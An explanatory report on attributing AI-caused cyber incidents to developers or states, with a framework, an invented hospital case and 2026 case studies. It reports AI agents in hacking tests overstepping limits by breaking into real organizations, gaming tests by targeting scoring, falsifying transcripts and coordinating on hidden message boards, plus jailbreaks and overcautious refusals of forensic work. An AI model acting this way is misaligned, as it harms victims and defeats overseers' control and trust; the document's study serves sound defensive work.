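# Attributing a Major AI Incident to a Developer or a State

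## What has to be attributed, and to whom

Attribution is a reasoned finding about who or what caused an incident, given with a degree of confidence. Intelligence agencies do it for cyberattacks, and epidemiologists do something similar for outbreaks. When an artificial intelligence (AI) system may have caused the harm, attribution means establishing which system acted, who ran it, who built it, and whether a government was behind it. Attribution is harder when the harm crosses a border, because the victims, the machines and the companies then fall under different governments, which may not believe one another.

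In an invented case, an AI agent cripples the network of a hospital in country A one night. Doctors lose access to patient records, and ambulances go to other hospitals. The commands came from rented servers in country B. Traces on the hospital's machines suggest that the agent was running a model first trained by a company in country C. By morning, ministers in A are asking who did this, and B and C are both candidates.

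"Who did this" contains at least five questions:

1. Was AI a cause of the harm at all?
2. Which model acted?
3. Who operated it?
4. Who developed it?
5. Did a state direct the act, permit it, or fail to prevent it?

Investigators can be nearly certain about one of these and still know very little about the next.

### Models, agents and logs

The AI models discussed here are programs that have learned, from enormous amounts of text and other data, to produce text, computer code and commands. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. The developer is the organization that trained the model. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can act over many steps. The operator is the person or body that deployed the model or agent in the case at hand. A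 company that tests its own model is both developer and operator, but more often the two are separate parties with no connection to each other.

With a hosted model, the weights stay on a company's computers and customers send in requests over the internet, so the company can log inputs, outputs, tool calls, times and accounts. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and run, and has no record of what people do with them.

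The two categories overlap. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that some businesses host open-weight models for paying customers. An attacker who rents a model this way leaves logs with the host rather than the developer. Operators keep the entire record to themselves only when they run the model on their own hardware.

It is unclear how often that will happen. Chocron and colleagues expect even malicious operators to keep using hosted models, which are convenient and include the most capable ones. But operators who avoid hosted models lose only a modest amount of capability. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year. According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute, the 2026 edition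 found that misuse of open-weight models is especially hard to prevent and trace.

### Was AI a cause at all?

An AI tool on an attacker's server may have had nothing to do with the damage. The OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, describes a hacker who set a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to attack targets on its own. Those attacks failed because the agent could not get past authentication. The hacker's manual attacks, which used conventional methods, succeeded in extracting data. Part of the entry is itself AI-generated, so its details should be treated with some caution. An investigator who found the agent's traces and the missing data together could easily have blamed the agent for the theft. In the hospital case, the agent might have done no more than map the network before a person used a stolen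 password to shut the network down.

A serious attack does not necessarily involve AI. In August 2026 the cybersecurity expert Ciaran Martin complained that little attention had gone to a cyberattack, apparently by the Iranian state, that came very close to disrupting water supplies in parts of the United States. Martin wrote that the attack had "nothing whatsoever to do with AI."

The most useful public count is *AI Hacking Incidents*, an online tally of cyberattacks since January 2023 in which somebody has stated or credibly suspected the use of AI. By November 17, 2026 it held 289 reported attacks, which its compilers grade by the strength of the evidence:

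| Grade | Attacks | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 146 | The model provider, the victim, a government or the primary investigator states that the attackers used AI, and has evidence such as provider records or recovered prompts |
| Strong | 110 | A credible security firm or agency infers AI use from what the attackers left behind, such as code that a language model appears to have written |
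| Suspected | 33 | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand, or an attacker's own claim |

A grade of "confirmed" means only that AI played some part in the operation. The attacker's identity may still be unconfirmed, and the attack might have succeeded without AI. In 197 of the 289 cases, AI only assisted a human, and some of those are scams that used a cloned voice or a faked video call. The compilers classified only 25 of the 289 as attacks that AI ran on its own.

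Most of the attacks also lack independent corroboration. Of the 289, 57 were reported by two or more independent publishers, 201 by one, and 31 only by an incident database. A case can therefore reach the top grade based on one company's account of what happened on its own service. That account may well be right, since the company has the logs, but outsiders have little to check it against.

The compilers also say that they count published reports, and that they will have missed some attacks and gotten others wrong. They count 5 attacks in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 so far in 2026. Some of that increase surely comes from more attacks and some from more people looking for them, and the tally can't separate the two. It is good evidence that attackers use AI, but much weaker evidence of how much harm AI has caused.

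### From the model to a government

Even if the investigators in country A are satisfied that the agent did the damage, they may not know which model it ran. No report names a model for 170 of the 289 attacks in the tally. A victim sees commands arriving, but many different models could have written them. For example, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had more than 17,000 recorded events from an intrusion but did not know whether a hosted or an open-weight model was behind them, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

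Knowing which model was used still leaves many possible operators. A popular hosted model has many customers, and an open-weight one could be running anywhere. Even the right customer account may lead to the wrong person. The tally includes several cases of "LLMjacking," in which intruders run models using stolen cloud credentials. An agent may also follow instructions that someone has hidden in a web page it reads, which puts it under the control of someone other than its operator. Attribution is even harder when several agents interact. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that when agents trigger one another's behavior, responsibility spreads out in ways that "resist clean attribution."

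Identifying a model's developer is the easiest step, at least for an unmodified commercial model, because the product name identifies the company. But the model in the hospital case was only first trained in country C, and somebody else may have retrained it since, perhaps to remove its refusals. Investigators who know the developer also still know little about the operator's nationality or motives. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the developer was American and the suspected operator was a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, the group had the model do reconnaissance, break-ins and data theft across roughly 30 targets.

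Tracing an incident to a company in C or a rented server in B does not show that either country's government was responsible. Even if B's government owned the server, the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, considers origin in government infrastructure "usually insufficient evidence" for blaming that state. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) cites that passage and separates three findings, none of which proves another: which state's system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment.

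One example is NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and did an estimated $10 billion of damage across 65 countries. US prosecutors indicted six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020, but no public document shows who authorized the malware to spread beyond Ukraine.

The hospital investigators would also need different evidence for each accusation they might make against a state. They need orders, or something close to them, to show that B directed the attack, and proof that officials knew about it to show that B permitted it. A claim that B failed to prevent the attack depends on what B could reasonably have done, and it could hold even if B didn't know the attack was coming. The state behind the attack, if there is one, might be neither B nor C.

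### Explanations that look alike from outside

All of this matters because quite different events could leave the same traces on the hospital's network.

*A deliberate state attack.* A government ordered it, and used rented servers and a foreign model to keep its distance.

In *criminal misuse*, a gang wants a ransom or data to sell. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) describes hackers who got around the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude and, at times, OpenAI's ChatGPT, and took 150 gigabytes of taxpayer and voter data from Mexican government agencies. A foreign spy service might have picked the same targets, so the choice of victim doesn't rule out a criminal motive. Chocron and colleagues describe a lone operator in what appears to be the same breach, so published accounts disagree even on how many people were involved.

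*An agent may have exceeded its task*, without anyone meaning to harm the hospital. OpenAI (2026) reported that its own models carried out the Hugging Face intrusion during an internal test. Chocron and colleagues describe a more ordinary case, in which a badly configured price-checking agent floods another company's service with requests. That company could mistake the requests for an attack.

*Stolen weights.* Someone copied the model from the company in C and ran it elsewhere. The company could search its logs, find nothing, and honestly deny involvement, even though its model did the damage. In a discussion that the Federation of American Scientists (2026) wrote up, participants worried that many AI companies are vulnerable to intruders, insiders, and undetected break-ins.

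In a *false flag*, the attacker plants evidence to make another party look guilty. AI makes one version of this very easy, because anybody can download an open-weight model from country C, and an attacker who wants C blamed has a good reason to pick one. A model's country of origin is therefore poor evidence of the attacker's nationality.

A government that picks the wrong explanation for an attack may do serious damage. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND, a US research organization, in which current and former officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody knew who was behind it. If it was China, the players saw an act of war and wanted to move forces to head off Chinese action around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they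 wanted China in a coalition. If it was an AI agent outside anyone's control, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. They did not think they could do these things at once.

The players did find some steps worth taking regardless of who was responsible, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised. The exercises don't show how likely such a crisis is, and the designers withheld the culprit on purpose. But the exercises do show that the players wanted a quick way to find an agent's origin or owner, and a way to tell an accident from an attack.

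### Three kinds of attribution

People who agree on the facts may still use "attribution" for different acts. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three. Chinese and European lawyers wrote the paper together, so the distinction at least has support on both sides of one of the more distrustful relationships in the field.

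In technical attribution, forensic specialists establish where an operation came from, what methods it used and what machines it ran on. In the hospital case, they might conclude with high confidence that the commands came from a particular server in B and that the agent ran a modified version of C's model.

Political attribution is a government's decision to name a culprit. Ministers in A might announce that B was responsible, relying on intelligence they do not publish. They might also know who did it and stay silent because they need B's cooperation on something else.

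Legal attribution is a finding that a party is responsible under law. International law has its own tests for whose conduct counts as a state's. Chen and colleagues stress that a political accusation cannot by itself justify countermeasures, the otherwise unlawful steps an injured state may take in response. They add that AI complicates legal attribution because a system that acts with little human intervention obscures the human agency on which state responsibility has traditionally been based.

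### Who holds the evidence

Chocron and colleagues describe an "observability gap." The people on the receiving end of an agent can see what it does but not the model account behind it. The company hosting the model can see the account and the requests, but not what the agent went on to do in the world. Neither can connect the two alone. In the hospital case the evidence would be scattered more widely still:

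| Party | What it holds | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital in A | Network records, malicious files, times, source addresses | The model, the account, the instructions |
| Server company in B | Customer and payment details, traffic records, perhaps the disks | Anything the customer encrypted or wiped |
| Company hosting the model, if there is one | Logs of inputs, outputs, times and accounts | The agent's actions outside the model |
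| Operator | The agent's instructions, tools and settings | The inner workings of a hosted model |
| Developer in C | The original weights, training records, test results | Use of any copy that runs elsewhere |
| Intelligence agencies | Intercepted messages, informants | Varies, and they may be unwilling to publish what they have |

The hospital has every reason to share what it knows, but it knows the least about who was responsible. The operator, the developer and the authorities in B are all suspects, and they know more or can find out more.

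Cyber attribution and inquiries into the origin of pandemics have already faced much of this. Cyber attribution deals with the same sort of traces, and its practitioners have long experience of linking machines to people, and people to governments, while an opponent plants false clues. But they usually assume that somebody meant to break in, whereas inquiries into a pandemic's origin cannot assume intent. Scientists investigating COVID-19 had to weigh a natural spillover from animals against a laboratory accident, and many of the samples and records that might have settled the question were held by a state that stood to take the blame.

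## Incidents in which the developer named itself

In several AI incidents of 2026, the company whose models had broken into computer systems also held the crucial records and admitted its models were responsible, so no government had to accuse anyone. Attribution is unlikely to get much easier than this, yet some of these cases still took months to become public.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

When Hugging Face disclosed on July 16, 2026 that an autonomous agent had broken into its production systems, it did not know who was responsible. It had already worked out from more than 17,000 logged events how the agent got in and which credentials it had taken. It also knew that the agent worked from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and received commands through public web services. Hugging Face had brought in forensic specialists and gone to law enforcement.

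Hugging Face had guessed that the model was either open-weight or a hosted one that someone had jailbroken (tricked out of its safeguards). Both guesses were slightly off. OpenAI was running its own models in an internal test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. One was GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards, but a research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the work. Because OpenAI was both developer and operator, there was no customer account to trace. Even if Hugging Face had persuaded every AI company to search its customers' records, the search would probably have found nothing.

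Hugging Face first gave the logs to hosted models, which refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in house. A Chinese model therefore did much of the forensic work on an intrusion by American models. This caused no trouble here, but if the suspects had been Chinese, somebody would surely have asked whether the analysis could be trusted.

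Meanwhile, OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were the intruders, and it worried that it might be one of the victims. According to OpenAI's August technical report, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the breach had affected its data. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the contact to July 16, based on a video of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The written report is later and more specific, so July 17 is probably right.

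OpenAI found out partly by luck. On July 19 a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity around Artifactory, the store of software packages that OpenAI's test environment used. Agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Responders traced the activity to an account on another company's storage service, where agents had been leaving files. Some of those files contained Hugging Face credentials, and on July 20 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again so that it could replace them.

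Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them, because its intruder had taken them. It had also found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* likewise reports that OpenAI did not make the connection until this exchange. OpenAI went public the next day.

The evidence for this attribution was good. An attacker could have planted a hostname, but OpenAI and Hugging Face had separately found the same credentials and storage account, and neither had published them. The attribution therefore did not rest on OpenAI's word alone. That matters because a confession can be self-serving, and at least one commentator asked in a headline whether the affair was a marketing stunt. It is unclear whether Hugging Face had recognized the hostname as OpenAI's before July 20.

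### What each side could see

Hugging Face later published a fuller timeline, which the security expert Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. It covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. Hugging Face could reconstruct them because the agent had launched the attack from a hijacked application, run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and had left logs there that a more careful intruder would have wiped. Hugging Face retrieved some of these logs while it was fighting off the intrusion, matched the agent's commands with its own platform records, and saw that the agent was submitting answers to a test.

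OpenAI held the agents' messages and written reasoning all along, but nobody had connected the evidence. On June 27 an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board, and the on-call team decided the run did not have to stop. In early July the agents overloaded Artifactory, causing an outage. Responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They fixed the vulnerability they knew about and let the tests resume on July 7. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access as early as May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what the agents were doing. The alert of July 19 came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

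Investigators also had a great deal to read. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Agents had falsified small parts of some of their own transcripts, so even a developer's internal logs need checking.

The two companies' first public accounts did not match. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI described stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset that ran code in its data-processing pipeline. OpenAI's account also left out what data its models had accessed and for how long.

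OpenAI's August report clears up most of the discrepancy. The agents found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and used them to publish a malicious dataset. When Hugging Face's servers processed the dataset, it exploited flaws in the company's software. Each company had begun with the part of the attack it could see best. But the full explanation took another five weeks. If the companies had been enemies, people could have spent that time arguing that one of them was lying or that there had been two intruders.

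Accounts of the motive also differed. Hugging Face initially wrote about an "adversary" and about separating real damage from decoy activity. OpenAI said on July 21 that the models were cheating and trying to get the test solutions. METR's investigators, who read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents seemed more focused on how the scoring program worked than on stealing answers. All of this is compatible with an accident, but reaching that conclusion required access to the transcripts.

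Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, quickly accepted that OpenAI had meant no harm. At that point it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement, and the FBI declined to comment to Forlini. Schneier asked why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under US computer-crime law, which is a separate question from who caused the incident.

### The Medicare portal

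Hugging Face at least knew that somebody had broken in. The Australian government had no idea until OpenAI told it.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. Press reports by Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, and AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) fill in some later steps. Dates and times are Australian:

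| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach, after a retrospective review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | Staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox |
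| September 15 | The agency confirms that the vulnerability is real, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre receives a report |
| Nine days after the email | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the breach |
| September 22 | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

AsiaOne reports that Albanese dated the breach to July 18, which is almost certainly a slip for June 18. The tabled documents date the breach to early on June 19 in Australia, when it was still June 18 in the United States, and Albanese was in New York when he gave the date. Coker, citing a press conference Albanese gave there, also dates the breach to June.

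OpenAI took 83 days to notify anyone in Australia, and it had a written account of the incident for the last 29 of them. Albanese called this "way too long." The government then lost more time because OpenAI's email, headed as a notice about a security vulnerability, went to an inbox for tips about software flaws. The email did explain that an OpenAI model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But the staff first checked whether the flaw existed, as they would with any such tip.

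Confirming a flaw doesn't show who has used it or what they took. AsiaOne reported that Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said officials were unsure what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them twelve days after the email. Even then, Albanese said he assumed the research had a commercial purpose. Australia ordered a review that would also examine why its security agencies had missed the breach.

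The evidence for attributing the Medicare breach to OpenAI is weaker than in the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face had detected the intruder and could check OpenAI's findings against its own, whereas in these accounts of the Medicare breach, all the evidence pointing to OpenAI came from OpenAI. The attribution is probably correct, because a company has little apparent reason to confess falsely to hacking a government. But OpenAI also said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. That assurance was in its interest, so Australian officials had good reason to investigate it themselves.

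The Medicare case also shows that a developer may not know what its own agents have done. On July 28, OpenAI told the public that its review had so far found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion. That may still be true, since the Medicare breach was much smaller. But the breach had happened more than five weeks earlier, and OpenAI's spokesperson later said the company had learned of it only in August.

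### Test escapes at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement in July prompted Anthropic to review its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the review on July 23, checked 141,006 test runs, and found by the next day that its Claude models had broken into three real organizations. Each model had been doing a hacking exercise and had been told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Anthropic contacted all three on July 27. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

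In one of these incidents, Claude published a malicious software package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python code. PyPI's automated defenses removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. Outsiders caught the malware, but Anthropic worked out where it had come from.

Anthropic's first search also missed a case. In September, it disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which it had found while gathering transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It also retracted part of the explanation it had published in July, less than six weeks earlier, which said that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic now thought that Claude's reasoning had been biased toward that conclusion, and that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims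 about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. Its finding about which models were responsible did not change.

Meta and Google were less forthcoming. The Meta case came out through unnamed sources. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. According to Reuters (2026), Meta then confirmed that a breach had happened and blamed an error by its testing contractor, Irregular. It is unclear who first traced the breach to Meta's model.

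Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, also during a test by Irregular, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Google knew by July. It confirmed the incidents in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them (Willison, 2026). Google said it had not thought they warranted disclosure, because Gemini did no harm and stopped each time it identified the target as real. That threshold may be defensible, but Google applied it privately to its own incidents.

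Irregular also ran tests behind some of the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, so models from four competing developers reached the internet from one contractor's test environments. If the victims had compared evidence and found a common source, they might well have concluded that a single attacker was responsible and looked for the wrong kind of culprit.

In another case the operator was a government body, the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that the institute reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions during tests in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. The institute's paper, quoted in Willison's notes, counts 19 instances of unsanctioned behavior across 122 attempts, some of them by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst one, the agent tried to slip malicious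 code into a stranger's software project, used false names to email its maintainers, and set up a second account to vouch for the code. Someone noticed and publicly warned that it was malware. If that person had traced the accounts to the institute and accused the British state of running the attack, the accusation would have been right about the operator but wrong about the intent.

### What outsiders found without help

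Outsiders made some attributions without waiting for the developer. Willison describes a September report in which four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, showed that OpenAI's agents had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis. Three of the four then reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public registry of code packages, in May, and that OpenAI had not disclosed the attack. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own sites for similar activity and found edits by OpenAI's agents, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and hundreds of thousands of data queries.

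These exceptions suggest that a developer can't count on keeping such incidents quiet. But the conditions made attribution easier, because the wiki agents had left plenty of readable text in public and Wikimedia already knew whose agents to look for. Nobody outside OpenAI had that kind of help with the Medicare portal. When there is no public trail, investigators face a harder technical problem in tying an agent to a particular company's logs.

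### If the developer had been silent, or foreign

Schneier wrote that if the models behind the Hugging Face intrusion had come from a Chinese company, "this would be an international crisis." He didn't explain why, but the details of the attack make the reason clear.

To anyone without OpenAI's logs, much of the July attack would look like espionage. The agents took credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging. They downloaded four private code repositories, and they encrypted one archive and split it into five parts before uploading it. In May, OpenAI agents in an unrelated run had used other exposed credentials to set up a web relay on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI found no evidence linking the relay to the July attack, but a suspicious investigator could easily have taken it for preparation.

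Some evidence suggested a more innocent explanation. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to hacking tests. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Forlini also pointed out that the agent had issued every destructive cloud command as a dry run, which simulates the action without carrying it out. However, this evidence did not rule out espionage, since spies are also careful and a failed AI test would be a good cover story.

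If OpenAI had kept quiet, American investigators would probably still have identified it eventually. They had a complaint from the victim, and Hugging Face's evidence contained an OpenAI hostname. US authorities could also have demanded records from the companies whose services the agents had used. But nobody in Australia was investigating the Medicare breach, and without OpenAI's email it might never have been discovered.

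If the developer had been in a rival state, the hostname might still have identified the company. But the victim could not have compared credentials with the company, and would have had no transcripts showing what the agents were after. It could not have ruled out a customer's attack, a stolen copy of the model, an accident or a government order.

Asking the company might have made things worse. If a government had asked OpenAI on July 17 whether its models were responsible, OpenAI would presumably have answered, truthfully, that it had no reason to think so. Four days later it would have had to retract that answer. Companies that already work together would see this as an honest mistake, but the same retraction from a company in a hostile country would make its first answer look like a lie.

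A confession might not have helped much either. Hugging Face believed OpenAI because it could check the story against its own evidence, and because the two companies were on good terms. All four developers in these cases are American, and Australia is a US ally. A company in a rival state could announce that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on a test, but its government would want it to say the same thing if the government had ordered the break-in.

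A company might also decide that saying nothing is safer. After OpenAI reported the Medicare breach, Australia's Prime Minister publicly rebuked the company, and his government sought advice on whether to refer the matter to the police. Google said nothing about Gemini's break-ins and faced no consequences for two months.

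## How a cyberattack is traced to a state

When no company comes forward, investigators have to work backward from what the attacker left behind. This is slow, and outsiders can rarely check all of it.

### Machine, person and responsible party

Tracing an attack can mean finding the machine it came from, the person who launched it, or the party ultimately responsible. Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity scholar at Stanford, draws this distinction in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016).

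In the hospital case, the machine is the rented server in B. Investigators can find it easily because its address is in the hospital's network records. But the server may only relay commands from somewhere else, and attackers often chain several relays across countries. At each relay, investigators need help from another company and perhaps another government.

The person is whoever started the agent. A payment record, a reused nickname or a single login from a home connection might identify them. The responsible party is whoever ordered the attack or paid for it. That could be a ministry or a gang, but the person may also have acted on their own behalf.

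The security firm Mandiant took all of these steps in *APT1* (2013), a report on a group that had stolen data from at least 141 organizations. Mandiant watched the attackers log in to the computers they used as relays, and traced most of the connections to Shanghai. In 97% of 1,905 sessions, the attacker's keyboard was set to simplified Chinese. Mandiant also followed a few nicknames, such as "UglyGorilla," across the internet. It argued that the group was probably Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, which was based in the part of Shanghai where much of the activity originated. In 2014 US prosecutors charged five officers of the unit and alleged that one of them was UglyGorilla. China denied the allegations.

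Investigators don't have to take these steps in order. An informant in a ministry could tell an intelligence agency who ordered the hospital attack before anyone finds the server.

### The evidence at each layer

Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan (2015), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, reject the idea that attribution is a technical problem that is either solvable or not. They treat it as a matter of degree, which depends on the investigators' time and skill, the attacker's mistakes, and how much a government cares about the answer. They divide the work into three layers:

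| Layer | Question | Evidence in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | How did the attack work? | Malicious files, commands, server addresses, times |
| Operational | What kind of operation was it, and who could have run it? | Planning, cost, skill, choice of victim, any inside knowledge |
| Strategic | Who was responsible, and why? | Motives, relations between A and B, intelligence sources |

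Analysts move back and forth between the layers. For example, if the forensic specialists found that the agent had gone straight to an obscure backup system, somebody would need to ask who could have known it was there.

The most useful technical clues are often in the attacker's infrastructure, meaning the servers, domain names, and accounts used to rent them. Attackers reuse these because replacing them takes money and effort. Shared infrastructure links one attack to another, but it doesn't show that a government was responsible. If analysts link the hospital attack to a group that they already believe works for B, their attribution to B is no more reliable than the earlier work on that group.

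Programmers also reuse their own code, so investigators compare new malware with old. A match can mislead them, because other attackers copy code that leaks.

The hours attackers work are a clue to where they live. If their logins cluster between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. in one time zone, they may have office jobs there. But many countries can share a time zone. Beijing, for example, has the same office hours as Singapore, Manila and Perth.

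The choice of targets helps analysts at the operational and strategic layers. A group that steals only the files of one country's exiled dissidents probably works for that country, while an attack on a hospital is weaker evidence of who is responsible.

Intelligence agencies can sometimes skip most of this reasoning. In 2018 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that the Netherlands' intelligence service had broken into the network of Cozy Bear, a Russian hacking group, and into a security camera that showed who entered its offices. Such evidence can directly identify the people involved and the responsible party. Governments are least willing to publish this kind of evidence, because the other side would then cut off the access.

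### "Likely" and "high confidence"

Intelligence analysts rarely have proof, so they report how sure they are, and they do so on two separate scales.

One scale measures probability. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US standard for written analysis, "likely" means a probability of 55–80%, "very likely" means 80–95%, and "almost certain" means 95–99%.

The other scale measures how well supported the judgment is. High confidence generally means good information from several sources. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but lacks corroboration. Low confidence means the information is fragmentary or its sources are questionable.

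The probability of a claim is different from analysts' confidence in their judgment of it. Somebody who has tossed a coin thousands of times can have high confidence that the chance of heads is about even. In the hospital case, analysts might judge that B's military *likely* ordered the attack, but have low confidence in that judgment because it rests on one informant they have never met. A second informant might raise their confidence without changing the probability. The directive tells analysts not to state probability and confidence in the same sentence, because readers mix them up.

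Agencies can reach the same conclusion with different levels of confidence. In January 2017, the CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Russia's government had tried to help Donald Trump's election chances, while the National Security Agency had moderate confidence.

A judgment made with high confidence can still be wrong. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies had high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs, but it was not.

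A 2018 guide from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence describes high confidence in a cyber attribution as evidence beyond a reasonable doubt, with no reasonable alternative, which comes close to a statement of probability. Private companies now make many of the public attributions and are not bound by the guide, so readers usually have to guess what a company means by high confidence.

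### Olympic Destroyer

On February 9, 2018, as the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware began disabling the computers that ran the Games. The stadium's Wi-Fi failed, the official website went down, and some spectators could not print their tickets. Technicians worked through the night to restore the systems.

Researchers named the malware Olympic Destroyer and soon found that it resembled the work of hackers from three countries. The part that wiped files looked like code from Lazarus, a North Korean group. Other fragments resembled tools that Chinese groups had used. The malware spread through a network in a similar way to NotPetya, which was Russian.

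The best clue pointed to North Korea. Microsoft's development tools add a hidden record of their version numbers, known as the Rich header, to the programs they build. Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, found that the header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component exactly matched the header in a piece of Lazarus malware. Few analysts look at this record, so it seemed unlikely that anyone would fake it.

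Kaspersky's researchers then found that the header did not match the rest of the program. The header described tools from the late 1990s, but the code referred to a software component that did not exist at that time. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program into this one, so it no longer counted as evidence against North Korea. Because anyone with both files could repeat the comparison, it hardly mattered that Kaspersky was a Russian firm.

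Exposing the forgery did not show who had made it. According to Andy Greenberg's book *Sandworm* (2019), Michael Matonis, an analyst at the security firm FireEye, found better evidence in the servers and domain names the attackers used. He began with a malicious document connected to the Olympics attack and found others made with the same tool, some aimed at Ukrainian targets. He traced the servers behind those documents to a domain name that the FBI had already listed in a warning about the 2016 breaches of US state election systems. The United States blamed those breaches on the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

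US intelligence officials had reached the same conclusion within weeks of the attack, according to the Washington Post. US prosecutors did not bring public charges until October 2020, when they included Olympic Destroyer in an indictment of six GRU officers that also covered NotPetya. Russia also had an obvious motive, since the International Olympic Committee had barred its team from competing under the Russian flag for doping. The officers are presumably in Russia, so no court has tested the evidence.

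The forgers failed because they changed a label but not the contents, and reused servers. More careful forgers might have avoided both mistakes. Nobody knows how often false flags succeed, because the known cases are the ones that failed.

### GTG-1002

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 was an early test of these methods on an operation run mostly by AI. Anthropic could read what the attackers had typed because it hosted the model.

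Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's announcement expressed high confidence in this attribution. The full report states it as fact, without giving a confidence level or its reasons, although several pages explain how the attack worked.

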